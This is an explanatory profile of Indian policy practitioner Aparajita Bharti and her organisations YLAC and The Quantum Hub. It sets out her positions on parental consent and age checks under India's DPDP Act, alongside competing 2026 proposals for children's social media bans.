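# Aparajita Bharti: her career and her positions on children's online safety and technology policy in India

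## Her career and the two organisations she co-founded

Aparajita Bharti is an Indian public-policy practitioner who works on technology regulation, particularly how the law should treat children online. She co-founded two organisations in Delhi. Young Leaders for Active Citizenship (YLAC), which she and Rohit Kumar launched in June 2016, runs courses that teach young people how policy is made and, more recently, how to stay safe online. The Quantum Hub (TQH), founded in 2017, is a research and advisory firm that helps clients form and argue for positions on public policy. Most of her published work on technology concerns the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 (the DPDP Act), which defines everyone under 18 as a child and will require companies to get a parent's consent before handling a child's data.

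### From an MP's office to Snapdeal

Bharti took a business degree at the University of Delhi and began her policy career working for a politician. EducationWorld's *Public policy teachers* (2017), a short article on YLAC, lists her as a former LAMP fellow (a legislative assistant to a member of Parliament) at PRS Legislative Research, a Delhi think tank, and mentions a year with N.K. Singh, an MP of the Janata Dal (United) party. That year was probably her fellowship, since LAMP fellows work for MPs. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Aparajita Bharti*, a profile of her as a former student, she was in the first group of LAMP fellows. She then held a second fellowship at the Tony Blair Faith Foundation, where she worked on bringing people of different faiths together for social projects.

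In 2012 she joined the first class of Oxford's Master of Public Policy, which had 38 students of 17 nationalities. She chose the degree because she wanted a career in policy, her training was in business, and public policy was still largely unexplored as a discipline in India. For her summer project, the school placed her at the London office of the mining company Rio Tinto. She has said the placement showed her "how things work in the policy team of a company".

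Her first job after Oxford was at Snapdeal, an Indian e-commerce start-up, where she joined the government partnerships and corporate affairs team and liaised between the company and the government. Because the firm was young, she could do senior work as a junior employee, including meeting ministers and drafting recommendations for the government's e-commerce policy. The job brought her into technology policy, which nothing in her earlier jobs had pointed to, and meant that she first worked on technology regulation for a company that would be subject to it. The Blavatnik School of Government does not record what she recommended, so the job is evidence of her training rather than her views.

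By July 2017 she had left her job as a manager for corporate affairs and communications at Snapdeal and was a consultant with Catalyst, which EducationWorld describes as a joint initiative of the American aid agency USAID and India's central government. By about the time TQH opened, she had worked for a legislator, a charity, two companies and a government-backed programme. The firm went on to seek roughly the same range of clients.

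### Young Leaders for Active Citizenship

Kumar and Bharti designed YLAC in 2015 and ran its first programme the following June, while Bharti was still at Snapdeal. Kumar, a graduate of IIT Bombay and Harvard's Kennedy School, had been a researcher at PRS and head of policy in the office of another MP, Jay Panda. He told EducationWorld that their time with PRS and the MPs had shown them how little most young people in Indian cities knew about the country's social and economic problems.

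One of YLAC's first two courses, Policy in Action, taught undergraduates and young professionals aged 18 to 28 policy analysis, public leadership and how to design advocacy campaigns. They then worked on a live project for an MP. Bharti told EducationWorld that YLAC's programmes were unique in being "experiential", and gave the work for an MP as an example. The course looks much like a short version of the fellowship she had held.

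The High School Achievers programme lasted three to four weeks and took pupils in their last four years of school. It combined classroom sessions with internships on non-profit organisations' projects in Delhi and Mumbai, and cost Rs 28,000 per pupil. In June 2017 YLAC ran summer programmes for 85 high-school pupils in the two cities. Even if all of them paid the full fee, YLAC would have earned only about Rs 2.4 million, the income of a small organisation.

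A fee of Rs 28,000 selects for well-off families, and this was deliberate. The Blavatnik School of Government describes YLAC as aiming in particular at young people from more elite families. Bharti said that many Indians with a lot of privilege may want to do something with it "but don't know what to do or how to do it", and that middle-class families tend to avoid dealing with the government unless they must. She argued that people with connections and education will have influence anyway, so it is worth teaching them early what the state does and how to press it on behalf of others.

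This has some merit, but it depends on the graduates using their skills for people unlike themselves, which is hard to check. Give's *Young Leaders for Active Citizenship*, a profile on an Indian donation platform, describes a large alumni network in cities across India and Nepal that uses its "knowledge, skills and privilege" to bring about change. That is a statement of purpose, and the profile gives no figures on what the alumni have done. The approach also leaves out most of the children whom a national law on children's data would affect.

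YLAC's later work on digital safety reaches some of them. Omidyar Network India, an investor and grant-maker, funded a pilot called Digital Champions through its Digital Society Challenge. The pilot ran in 30 affordable private schools, which charge fees low enough for families of modest income. According to the funder, it aimed to help high-school children deal with online risks such as misinformation and loss of privacy. Give describes Digital Champions as a nationwide programme that teaches high-school students about digital safety and well-being and gives them practical tools for dealing with threats. Omidyar Network India says that YLAC works in more than ten cities and that digital citizenship is a core part of its work.

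It is not known whether the lessons worked. The funder's account gives the pilot's aims and the number of schools but no results, and there seems to be no public evaluation, such as a test of what pupils knew before and after or a comparison with schools that did not take part. The pilot shows that YLAC has brought the subject into ordinary classrooms, but it does not show that such teaching makes children safer, which any argument for relying on digital literacy instead of legal restrictions would need to establish.

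Give lists YLAC as a for-profit private limited company, while EducationWorld and Omidyar Network India both call it a social enterprise. The descriptions are compatible, since "social enterprise" describes an organisation's purpose and a private limited company is one legal form it can take. YLAC's known income has come from course fees and from grants such as Omidyar's.

### The Quantum Hub

TQH sells help with public policy. IDR's *The Quantum Hub Consulting*, an entry on an Indian site about the development sector, gives its founding year as 2017 and its intended clients as development organisations, businesses and policymakers. The firm works with them at every stage of a policy, from the first research to the communications and advocacy strategy. According to TQH's recruitment text in foundit's *Manager, Public Policy*, staff track developments for clients, develop policy positions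 "pre-emptively" (presumably before a ministry has acted), and handle communications, partnerships and advocacy. An advertisement for analysts on LawSikho, a legal-education site, lists research that will help clients reach evidence-backed positions on policy in their sectors.

Technology is a large part of TQH's business, but not all of it. Deepro Guha, an associate director, has led research and advocacy on online gaming, digital competition, payments and the regulation of online intermediaries, according to a contributor biography (*Deepro Guha*, Tech Policy Press). Shubham Mudgil, a former analyst, lists work on public health as well as internet governance, telecom regulation and digital competition (*Shubham Mudgil*, Precision Development).

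Public profiles give less detail about who runs the firm alongside Bharti, but the two organisations evidently share senior people. Give lists Bharti and Kumar as YLAC's co-founders, along with four public policy managers, including Guha, which would be an unusual staff for a civic-education organisation on its own. Bharti has said that the two kinds of work complement each other and that she often uses examples from her consulting in her teaching. A 2023 paper on children's data also carries both organisations' names.

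Clients pay for TQH's work. *The Quantum Hub*, an entry on the legal-information site Nyaaya, refers to "a host of clients – both private and public" without naming them, and there appears to be no public list of clients or funders. Consulting firms commonly keep such lists private, and the practice does not indicate who paid for any particular paper, or whether anyone did.

TQH has been called a consulting firm, a policy firm and a think tank, and these labels create different expectations about its funding and independence. A consulting firm answers questions that clients bring and pay for, and publishes papers as a sideline or to show what it can do. "Policy firm" is vaguer because it identifies the subject but not the business model. A think tank normally chooses its own questions and lives on grants, donations or an endowment, which readers expect it to disclose. The descriptions closest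 to the firm favour the first label. Nyaaya describes it as "set up as a consulting firm", the Blavatnik School of Government uses the same term, and Precision Development calls it a "policy and research consulting firm". Since TQH also offers advocacy as a service, readers who see it called a "think tank" in a newspaper byline will have a slightly wrong idea of it, though they can still judge the quality of its arguments from the text.

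### The law on children's data

India took six years to get from a constitutional right to privacy to a data protection statute. In 2017 the Supreme Court held in the Puttaswamy case that privacy is a fundamental right, and in December 2019 the government brought a Personal Data Protection Bill to Parliament. That bill already defined children as people under 18 and required parental consent. Its ban on profiling, tracking and targeted advertising was narrower than the one in the eventual Act. It covered only "guardian data fiduciaries", which the regulator would designate because their services were directed at children or because they handled large volumes of children's data. The government withdrew the bill in August 2022. According to a timeline by the accounting and consulting firm EY (2025), the electronics and IT ministry then put a new draft out for consultation, and the Union Cabinet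 approved a fresh bill in 2023. Parliament enacted the DPDP Act that August.

The Act's central term is the data fiduciary. PIB's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025), a background note from the government's press office, defines it as an entity that decides why and how personal data is processed, alone or with others. A social network is one, and so is a school or a hospital. The duties towards children are in section 9, which DPDP Wiki's *Section 9* reproduces word for word:

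- Before processing any personal data of a child, a data fiduciary must obtain the verifiable consent of a parent or lawful guardian.
- It may not process data in a way likely to have a detrimental effect on a child's well-being.
- It may not track children, monitor their behaviour or direct targeted advertising at them.

The ban on tracking and targeting children applies even if a parent consents. The government can lift both the ban and the parental consent requirement for classes of data fiduciary or for particular purposes. It can also exempt a single data fiduciary for children above a certain age, if it is satisfied that the firm processes their data in a "verifiably safe" manner. This is the only provision in the Act that allows an age threshold below 18. Neither power extends to the rule against harming a child's well-being. According to PIB's summary, the penalty for breaching the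 duties towards children is up to Rs 200 crore (Rs 2 billion).

India's age threshold of 18 is high by international standards. The American children's privacy law stops at 13, and the European Union's data protection regulation uses 16 but lets member states go down to 13, according to a note on the Act by the law firm Economic Laws Practice (2026). A 16-year-old who can open an account alone in much of the world will therefore need a parent's consent in India. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, says the differences in age matter less to platforms than the work of adapting sign-up, consent and age checks to each country's expectations, but they do affect whether teenagers between 13 and 17 need permission.

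The *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025), from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), set out how a company must obtain the consent. The ministry published a draft in January 2025 and received 6,915 responses in the consultation. Under Rule 10 of the final version, either a child tells the platform that she is a child and names a parent, or the parent opens the account for her. The platform must then check that this person is an adult whom the authorities could identify if the law required it. If the parent is already a registered user, the platform can use reliable identity and age details it already holds. If not, the parent supplies such details, or a virtual token that stands for them, from a body the state has entrusted with issuing them. A parent can do this through a Digital Locker, an online store for official documents. IAPP notes that a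 token could spare parents from handing the documents themselves to every app.

The text of the rule has two gaps. The check establishes that the person consenting is an identifiable adult, but none of the four worked examples has the platform check that she is the child's parent. Rule 11, which covers adults with disabilities who have a lawful guardian, is stricter and requires the data fiduciary to verify that a court or other authority appointed the guardian. The second gap is that all four examples begin with someone disclosing that the user is a child, so a 14-year-old who enters a false date of birth never reaches the consent stage.

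Age assurance is the general term for any method of establishing a user's age or age range. Methods range from self-declaration to software that estimates age from a face to "hard" verification with an identity document. The text of section 9 contains no duty to verify age, although IAPP reads it as requiring this. Economic Laws Practice takes the more careful view that the Act does not prohibit self-declaration, but that a company relying on it alone risks the regulator's scrutiny. The firm suggests stronger methods where the service warrants them, such as checks against Aadhaar, the national identity system. Under either reading, the duty towards children pushes platforms to check everybody, because they cannot identify minors without a test that adults also take.

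The Fourth Schedule to the Rules sets out the exemptions. The table is based on the summary in *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) on the Processing of Personal Data of Children*, a guide from DSCI, an Indian industry body for data protection. Each exemption lifts both the consent duty and the ban on tracking and targeting, within the limits in the right-hand column.

| Who, or for what purpose | Limits |
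|---|---|
| Clinics, mental-health establishments and health professionals | Health services, as far as the child's health requires |
| Educational institutions | Tracking and monitoring for educational activities or the safety of enrolled children |
| Transport providers working for schools or childcare centres | Location during travel, for safety |
| Finding a child's real-time location | Her safety, protection or security |
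| Confirming that a user is not a child | Only what the check needs |
| Subsidies, benefits, certificates and licences | In the child's interests |
| Keeping harmful content, services or advertisements from a child | Only what this purpose needs |

The final Rules added the real-time location entry. The exemption for age checks lets a platform find out whether it needs a parent's consent without first having to get that consent. Ordinary social media and games, which are the focus of most of the argument about children online, get no exemption of their own.

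The duties towards children are not yet binding. The Rules came out in mid-November 2025 and take effect in stages. The provisions on the Data Protection Board, which will hear complaints and impose penalties, applied at once. Those on consent managers, companies that will help people give and withdraw consent in one place, followed a year later, and IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026) reported on 14 November 2026 that firms could now apply to register. Section 9 of the Act and Rules 10 to 12, which include the duties towards children, take effect eighteen months after the Rules came out. DPDP Wiki and Sharma's *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock* give the date as 13 May 2027, while DSCI puts it a day earlier.

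Preparations are uneven. In August 2026 the legal commentator Chaudhary (2026) called the Board "established in law, absent in fact" in *India's Data Protection Board*. In late November Verma (2026) still asked in *DPDP Dilemma* whether it was ready for the consent managers' applications. The government has also issued an order clarifying the consent requirements for children, which India Briefing covered in October in *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026). Some platforms have started preparing before the deadline. WhatsApp was testing an optional age confirmation for Indian users by August, according to Free Press Journal's *DPDP Act Impact*.

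## Her position on children's data, age checks and parental consent

Bharti set out her position most fully in *Navigating Children's Privacy and Parental Consent under the DPDP Act 2023*, a paper she wrote in November 2023 with three TQH colleagues, Nikhil Iyer, Rhydhi Gupta and Sidharth Deb. TQH and YLAC released it together, according to an IAPP news item, *Advocates study India's approach to child privacy in DPDPA* (2023). Parliament had passed the DPDP Act three months earlier, but the government was still drafting the Rules on how companies must obtain parental consent and would not finish them for another two years. The four authors opposed making people prove their age with a document and wanted the strength of the check to depend on how risky the service was for a child.

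### The case against one check for everyone

They argue that consent protects a child only if the parent who gives it understands what a company will do with the data, and they doubt that the law can count on this in India. They cite a National Statistics Office survey from 2020-21 in which fewer than 40 per cent of Indians knew how to copy or move a file on a computer, and fewer still knew how to use the internet. Younger people did better and rural households did worse, according to ThePrint's *Delhi think tank suggests how to keep kids safe online* (2023), which quotes the paper at length. In many homes, then, the parent whose consent the law requires probably understands the technology less well than the child does.

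If a parent in that position refuses the request, the child loses the service, and if she accepts it without understanding it, the child gains no protection. The strongest part of the case is that stricter verification helps with neither outcome, because it can prove only that an adult agreed, not that she knew what she was agreeing to.

The survey figure is only a rough measure of how many parents can give informed consent. It covers Indians in general, not parents specifically, and it measures a computer skill in a country where people mostly go online by phone. Someone who has never moved a file may still handle the household's payments on a phone. But understanding an explanation of profiling or data retention is harder than moving a file, so the share of parents who can give informed consent may well be lower than the survey suggests.

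The paper also counts lost access as a harm. It accepts that children need protection from abuse, bullying, exploitation, addiction and illegal content, but calls internet access "an important indicator of the opportunities an individual has". A rule that keeps a teenager offline therefore does some harm even if it works as intended. The paper also cites Danielle Citron of the University of Virginia, whose research suggests that constant monitoring can hurt children's development and their later social and economic prospects. Children who know that someone is watching may avoid using the internet to learn skills or try new activities. This research applies more to apps that let parents follow what a child does online than to the Act's consent rule, which involves a single request for permission rather than constant monitoring.

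The paper also recommends that policymakers consider shared devices, the gender divide and social norms about young women's use of the internet. ThePrint reports no figures on these points, but they could matter. If a mother and her two children share a phone, a platform may register only one account and one adult. Once the mother has verified herself, a child using the phone may be able to approve her own request. For girls, the greater danger is that their parents will refuse consent. A consent rule gives a formal veto to parents who already disapprove of their daughters going online, so even a rule with the same wording for boys and girls could keep more girls than boys offline.

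The authors also object to hard verification. They say that requiring identity documents or credit card details would exclude "vast swathes of society" and create stores of data that others could steal or misuse. They cite regulators in Australia and France, who had concluded that no existing method combined reliability, coverage of the whole population and respect for privacy. If every method has flaws, making one compulsory imposes its flaws on the whole country. Checking identity documents is fairly reliable but excludes people who do not have one to hand, while asking for a date of birth excludes nobody but is easily defeated by lying. The authors conclude that India should allow several methods.

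The final Rules weaken one of these objections, because with virtual tokens fewer companies need to hold copies of identity papers. The objection about exclusion still applies, because parents must have an official record of their identity and age and be able to use it online.

### Matching the check to the risk

The paper proposes proportionate age checks instead. A company would consider what data it processes, why, and with what risks, then choose the check that does the least harm to children's access, equity and safety online. A service that could seriously harm a child would need stronger evidence of age than one that could do little harm.

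To guide these choices, MeitY would publish a code of practice written with industry, parents' associations and organisations that work with children. The code would advise companies on age assurance and set out principles of privacy by design: collecting no more data than the service needs, being open about how the service uses it, and choosing suitable default settings. These principles do more than the age checks to address the worry about parents, because an account that is private from the start protects a child even if her parents have never opened the settings menu.

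The proposal would also encourage each platform to publish a self-assessment describing what data it collects, why it collects it, how it processes it, the risks to children, and the steps taken to reduce them. The platform would then use this assessment and the ministry's guidance to decide which age check suited its product.

IAPP describes the proposal a little differently, as a recommendation that the government devise tiers of age verification to help companies comply. Companies would then only have to work out which tier they belonged in, whereas if the ministry issued general principles, they would also decide what each level of risk required. The paper's wording, as quoted in ThePrint, is that platforms "may decide the age assurance mechanism", which suggests the version that gives companies more freedom. IAPP's item is a brief summary of another outlet's report, so it is less reliable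 on this point.

Two invented services illustrate how the scheme might work. The first is a maths-practice app that stores a nickname, a school year and test scores, with no advertising or chat. A leak would reveal little, and no stranger could use the app to reach a child. Its assessment might fit on a page, and it could reasonably take the user's word for her age. If it required an identity document, it would collect more sensitive data than it otherwise holds.

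The second is a video service where strangers can message one another and software picks each clip based on what the user has watched. Its assessment would have to cover contact from adults, harmful recommendations and the detailed record of each user's viewing. Since the Act bars companies from tracking children, the service also needs a fairly reliable way to identify them. It might estimate age from a selfie and offer another method to anyone who disputed the result. Under-18s' accounts could be private and closed to strangers' messages by default.

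Under this scheme, both services would still need a parent's consent, since a code of practice cannot remove a duty in the Act. The maths app could easily find out who was a child, but it would then have to ask a parent who might not understand the request. The proposal therefore helps more with identifying children than with uninformed consent, the problem the argument started from.

Without an exemption, Rule 10 requires the maths app and the video service to carry out the same check on the parent, regardless of the difference in risk. The Act's exemption for "verifiably safe" processing partly addresses this. Published assessments would help the government decide which services should get it, and a service like the maths app would be a plausible early candidate.

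### Self-assessment and facial estimation

Under this scheme, a platform would assess its own risk and choose its own check, and it would have good reason to understate that risk. Extra sign-up steps drive some users away, and a platform may no longer track or target advertising at users it identifies as children. According to ThePrint, publication is meant to counter this by exposing a platform's design and data practices to public scrutiny and allowing the Data Protection Board to hold the company to what it had written.

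This argument has some merit, because a company that publicly states that strangers cannot message children on its service gives the regulator a specific claim to test. But the proposal is only for the government to encourage these assessments, and the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer. Outsiders who read an assessment also cannot check whether it matches what happens on the company's servers. The Board is a weak safeguard for now, given the doubts about whether it is ready.

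The obvious fix is to make the assessments compulsory, with independent audits for the largest services, and leave the rest of the scheme intact. This would also address a gap raised at a 2024 webinar in which Bharti took part. According to Biometric Update's *India's data protection law must hold platforms accountable on child safety*, speakers concluded that the law lacked specific mechanisms for audits and for measuring impact.

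Letting companies choose their own checks would also benefit them. Without a list of TQH's clients, readers cannot tell whether any of them had an interest in the paper's conclusions. That uncertainty does not affect the evidence about parents' skills, which others can check, but it is a reason to want firmer safeguards on self-assessment than the public scrutiny the authors trust.

Facial estimation raises a different problem because it replaces one kind of sensitive data with another. ThePrint gives facial analysis as an example of what the authors would allow in place of documents, but people cannot change their faces the way they can cancel a stolen credit card. The *Statement on Age Gating* by SFLC.in, an Indian digital-rights organisation, lists biometrics among the sensitive information that age checks often collect. ThePrint reports no reply from the authors on this point. Their test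 for choosing a method refers to access, equity and safety but not to privacy, which they address only through the proposed code.

The code could still remove most of the objection if it applied data minimisation strictly. Software on the user's own phone could then estimate her age, tell the platform only whether she appeared to be over 18, and delete the picture. The code would have to specify these details rather than leave them to each platform.

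Accuracy is a harder problem, particularly in India. Faces change little between 17 and 19, so any software will misjudge many people close to the legal threshold. A platform that feared penalties might therefore ask for further proof from everyone who appeared to be under, say, 22. Many adults aged 18 to 21 would then have to produce a document. Most older adults would not, so this is still better than demanding documents from everyone. Australian and French regulators found that no existing method, including facial estimation, was good enough. That finding supports the paper's argument against a single compulsory method, but it doesn't particularly support facial estimation.

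### The 2024 webinar and the earlier YLAC panel

Bharti made the argument more briefly at the Citizen Digital Foundation's 2024 webinar. She said India "needs to be evaluated differently from the West" and that "putting the onus solely on parents in India won't work", because most parents lack the knowledge and resources to keep children safe online. She also repeated that the law must balance safety against internet access, this time stressing the economic opportunities it brings.

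The word "solely" leaves parents with some of the burden. In the remarks Biometric Update quotes, she did not say who should carry the rest. The 2023 paper places most of it on platforms, under guidance from the ministry.

Her point about the West is compatible with the paper's reliance on an American scholar and on Australian and French regulators. The technical limits of age checks are much the same everywhere, but her case for treating India differently rests on the local conditions that determine whom the checks exclude: who has documents, whose parents can read the request and who has a phone of her own.

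Before the Act existed, Bharti moderated a panel on children's data, a joint initiative of YLAC and ThePrint, while a parliamentary committee was examining the 2019 bill. The speakers included Ritesh Pandey, an MP on the committee, and Subhashish Bhadra of Omidyar Network India, which funded YLAC's digital safety pilot. They discussed the age of consent, the commercial profiling of minors and the trade-off between open access and safety. ThePrint's *How Personal Data Protection Bill treats privacy of children's data* reports the panellists' opinions but none of Bharti's, so the event is evidence of her interest in the subject but not of her views.

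The 2023 paper covers some of the issues the audience raised at the panel, including how informed parental consent really is, the digital gap between generations and the inequality between rural and urban families. Pandey said he had suggested to the committee that the age of consent should be no higher than 14. Parliament had settled on 18 by the time Bharti and her colleagues wrote their paper, and their reported recommendations concern how to apply that threshold and do not include lowering it. It is unclear whether she would have preferred a lower age.

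An author profile lists AI governance and gender among her fields. Apart from the paper's reference to young women's access, she does not appear to have set out a position on either field, or on social media bans, in any substantial article or interview.

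## The competing positions and the points on which they part

When Bharti and her colleagues published their paper in 2023, the main question was how companies should obtain a parent's consent. By 2026 India was also arguing over whether children should be on social media at all. On 6 March 2026 Karnataka's chief minister announced a social media ban for under-16s in his budget speech. Karnataka was the first Indian state to propose one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Global Social Media Bans Gain Steam With India, Indonesia* (2026). Andhra Pradesh announced plans for restrictions on under-13s at about the same time. Neither state had introduced a bill by late March (Sinha 2026, *India's Proposal for Age-verification Is a Blunt Response to a Complex Problem*). They may not have the power to pass one, because laws on the internet and communications normally fall to the Union government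 (Dash 2026, *Social media ban for children may be intrusive and hard to enforce*).

### An age limit

Kirti Dua, a lawyer with a three-year-old child, and Sharad Gupta, a paediatrician, petitioned the Delhi High Court in July 2026. The order that closed the case, *Kirti Dua and Anr. versus Union of India & Ors* (2026), records their requests. They wanted the government to restrict social media for under-13s, regulate what 13- to 16-year-olds see there and keep that older group off it overnight. Platforms would verify users with a system modelled on Digi Yatra, which uses face recognition to admit passengers to Indian airports. The system would use the Aadhaar identity of the child, or of the child and a parent.

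The two petitioners argue that India already has laws against much of what harms children online but enforces them weakly. The government's annual Economic Survey warned of digital addiction among the young, but the petitioners object that the measures it listed were voluntary and want binding legislation instead. Bar and Bench's *PIL filed in Delhi High Court to restrict children under 13* reports that they also cited a verdict against Meta in New Mexico and a Los Angeles jury's finding against Meta and Google over addictive design. The Los Angeles finding concerns how companies build their products, so it supports regulating design at least as well as it supports keeping children off the platforms.

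The Emerald Heights International School in Indore and its director petitioned the Supreme Court in October. They argue that the constitution makes the State responsible for protecting children, and that the State cannot leave the job to parents or "corporate goodwill", according to Roy's *Emerald Heights International School moves Supreme Court seeking curbs*. The school's main request is milder than the ban that headlines described. It asks for proportionate, privacy-preserving age checks, access that widens as children get older, and compulsory privacy settings on their accounts. It wants limits on children's accounts only if those safeguards fall short, according to IANS's *SC issues notice to Centre on plea seeking age-based restrictions for children* (2026). Much of this would fit the 2023 paper, but the school wants rules the government enforces, while the paper relied on guidance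 and published self-assessments.

Dua and Gupta's position is further from Bharti's. Under their scheme, restrictions depend on the child's age, whereas in the 2023 paper the strength of the check depends on how dangerous the service is.

### Parental consent

The DPDP Act already makes a parent's consent the main condition for handling a child's data, and the government has defended that choice. In September 2026 the Solicitor General told the Supreme Court that the Act appeared to cover the problem of minors on social media (Mohanty, 2026, *SC asks Centre to examine statutory safeguards for minors using social media*).

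He was answering the Just Rights for Children Alliance, an NGO that also favours parental consent but does not want to wait for the Act. A person under 18 cannot make a valid contract in India, and opening an account means accepting a company's terms, so the Alliance argues that every such agreement with a child is void. According to ThePrint's *SC seeks response of Centre on PIL seeking safeguards for minors* (2026), it wants platforms to admit minors only with a parent's or guardian's consent, and to verify that adult's identity and authority over the child. Checking that authority would close a gap in the Rules. The Alliance does not want to keep children off the internet altogether.

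The contract argument applies equally to a spelling app and to a service full of strangers, since a child cannot agree to the terms of either. The Alliance softens this by asking for verification that matches "the nature and risk of the service". Bharti and her co-authors applied much the same principle to checks on the child's age.

### Duties on platforms

At the 2024 webinar where Bharti spoke, Chitra Iyer, who runs the consultancy Space2Grow, called platforms' accountability "abysmally low". Arnika Singh, co-founder of Social & Media Matters, wanted continued pressure on companies to put users' safety before profit, and moderation that takes account of India's many local cultures. Biometric Update attributes the complaint about missing audits to the whole panel, so Iyer's and Singh's individual views on how audits should work are not on record.

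The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital-rights group, has made more detailed proposals. Its Apar Gupta wants an enforceable duty of care towards minors and an independent expert regulator. In August 2026 the foundation recommended accounts that are private by default, limits on contact from strangers and safeguards on recommendation software, all before anyone considers a blanket ban. CADE's *Internet Freedom Foundation publishes factsheet on children's use of social media* summarises the proposals.

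An exchange in the Delhi case shows why audits matter. The petitioners wanted Meta to adopt technology or audit systems for removing child abuse material. Meta's counsel replied that its proactive detection rate was 99.5 per cent on Facebook and 95.2 per cent on Instagram, according to Bar and Bench's *Banning social media for children a policy decision*. In Meta's published reports, such a rate is the share of the material it acted on that it found before a user reported it, so it leaves out material that nobody found. An outside auditor could search a sample of posts for missed material, which a company has little reason to do in its own assessment.

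The position closest to Bharti's is that of the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi. In *Parental Consent is a Conundrum for Online Child Safety*, Kakkar, Mohan and Dash (2025) share her doubts about informed consent and identity documents, and want companies to build safety into their services. But they object to letting private firms with commercial interests choose the method. The 2023 paper proposed roughly that, though under ministry guidance. They also want measures that go beyond data protection, through either an amendment to the Information Technology Act of 2000 or a new law on online safety.

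### Can parents supervise?

Bharti, the Centre's researchers and the school all doubt that parents can be relied on to supervise their children's use. Kakkar and colleagues cite a 2022 report that found that only 38 per cent of Indian households were digitally literate. The school says parents struggle to supervise or restrict use. This doubt leads some people to favour safer design and others an age limit, so it does not settle what should replace reliance on parents.

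Lack of skill is only part of the problem. BOOM's *Is Social Media The Real Villain In Children's Lives?* reports that Vikash Chourasia, a scientist at MeitY, told a safety conference that he had changed the app permissions on his child's phone and that the child had switched to a grandparent's within a week. It is one family, but few parents know more about phones than he does. Kakkar and colleagues also cite an Indian study in which parents often knew that their children had lied about their age, and some had helped them sign up. Such parents would probably approve a formal request without much thought.

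Supporters of consent can reply that it would at least give parents who now know nothing of their child's account the chance to refuse. It is not known how often parents would do so, because companies do not have to seek consent until May 2027. But the director of the law firm Pacta warned at the 2024 webinar that consent could make parents answerable for illegal things their children do online.

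### Can platforms check ages safely?

A well-designed age check need not reveal who someone is. Sinha describes zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic methods that let a person prove she is old enough without disclosing her date of birth or identity. The Indian government has reportedly considered a simpler method, in which the agency that runs Aadhaar would issue single-use tokens, similar to those in the Rules, confirming that a user meets the age requirement.

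Sinha objects that these protections would depend on technical choices that a later government could reverse unless the law required them. Aadhaar began as a way to distribute subsidies and is now used for much more. A parliamentary panel has already recommended identity checks for social media, dating and gaming apps. This is a good reason to write the safeguards into law, though it does not show that a token is unsafe as designed.

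Tokens do not resolve the 2023 paper's objection about exclusion, and they are poorly suited to shared phones. About 85.5 per cent of Indian households own at least one smartphone, according to Enakshi Ganguly of *Outlook Business*, but when several people share a phone, a check on the device may lock out adults or let in children.

The Union government has reportedly considered different rules for children under 12, those aged 12 to 16 and those aged 16 to 18. Every teenager would then be within about two years of an age boundary, so platforms that relied on facial estimation would have to ask for documents far more often than under a single threshold.

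The 2023 paper argued against hard verification partly by citing US court rulings, but the most important American decision since then went the other way. In June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-verification law by six votes to three. The law requires commercial websites to verify that visitors are adults, for example with a government identity document or transaction records, if more than a third of the site's material is sexual and harmful to minors.

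The result depended on how strictly the court reviewed the law. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), it had applied strict scrutiny, which requires the government to use the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest. It kept a federal law on online pornography blocked, partly because filtering software might protect children while burdening adults less. In *Paxton*, the majority reasoned that states may keep such material from minors, that this power includes asking for proof of age, and that the burden on adults is incidental. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law need only advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The three dissenters would have applied strict scrutiny.

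After *Paxton*, nobody can cite American courts as uniformly hostile to hard verification, so the paper has lost some of its legal support. But the ruling concerns material that states could already withhold from minors, and most of what teenagers see on social media falls outside that category. The court also did not decide whether document checks would exclude poorer users in a country like India, and the paper's practical objections remain as strong as they were.

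*Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* (2020), a case about government internet shutdowns, is a more relevant precedent than the American rulings, which do not bind Indian courts. According to Sinha, it requires limits on online access to be necessary, legitimate and proportionate. A compulsory Aadhaar check for every user would be harder to defend under that test than a light check on a risky service.

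### Does lost access cost children more than it protects them?

Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s, the only large test so far, took effect in December 2025. Platforms had removed 4.7 million accounts by early 2026, according to BOOM. Companies can therefore find and close young people's accounts in large numbers when the law requires it, but the figure does not measure how many children left social media, since many teenagers hold several accounts. BOOM also reports that teenagers moved to other platforms, borrowed devices, used accounts in adults' names or hid their location with a virtual private network (VPN). Australia's online safety regulator has said that the real impact will not be measurable for years.

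*Indian teens roll their eyes at talk of social media ban* (Krishnan, 2026) cites a 15-year-old in Delhi who said he and his friends could get round a ban with VPNs or false birthdays. A ban that some children evade may still keep others off social media, especially younger ones, but it is not yet known how many Australia's ban has kept off.

The research on harm gives a ban only modest support. Amy Orben of Cambridge and her colleagues have found that social media's effects on mental health are real but small, and fall mostly on children who are already struggling. Distressed children also go online more, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. India's Economic Survey cites studies linking social media addiction to anxiety and low self-esteem among people aged 15 to 24, but nearly all of them would be too old to be covered by an under-16 ban. Average effects on mood are weak evidence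 about grooming or blackmail with intimate images, which are rarer and can be devastating. The petitioners have a stronger case on those harms than on screen time.

The harms that parental consent rules and age limits could cause in India are plausible but unmeasured. BOOM reports that 33.3 per cent of women and 57.1 per cent of men have ever used the internet. Sinha fears that repeated demands for parental consent would lead some families to take phones away from girls altogether, and BOOM makes a similar point about age limits.

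Bharti's argument about access is stronger against parental consent than against a social media ban. A ban would still let children use search engines, learning apps and payment services. The DPDP Act requires parental consent for almost every service that handles the data of a child under 18, so a parent's refusal could cut the child off from more services. Bharti's argument is weakest against restrictions on under-13s, because the main platforms' own terms already exclude most of them. For that age group, Dua and Gupta are largely asking the state to enforce a limit that the companies set but do not enforce themselves.

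### Who should carry the duty?

Australia's social media ban penalises platforms for breaches, not children or parents (Telangana Today, 2026). A bill from an Indian MP, Lavu Sri Krishna Devarayalu, would also require companies to stop under-16s from opening accounts. A ban can therefore place the burden on companies, as a system of platform duties does. The two approaches differ in whether a company must exclude children or make its service safe for them.

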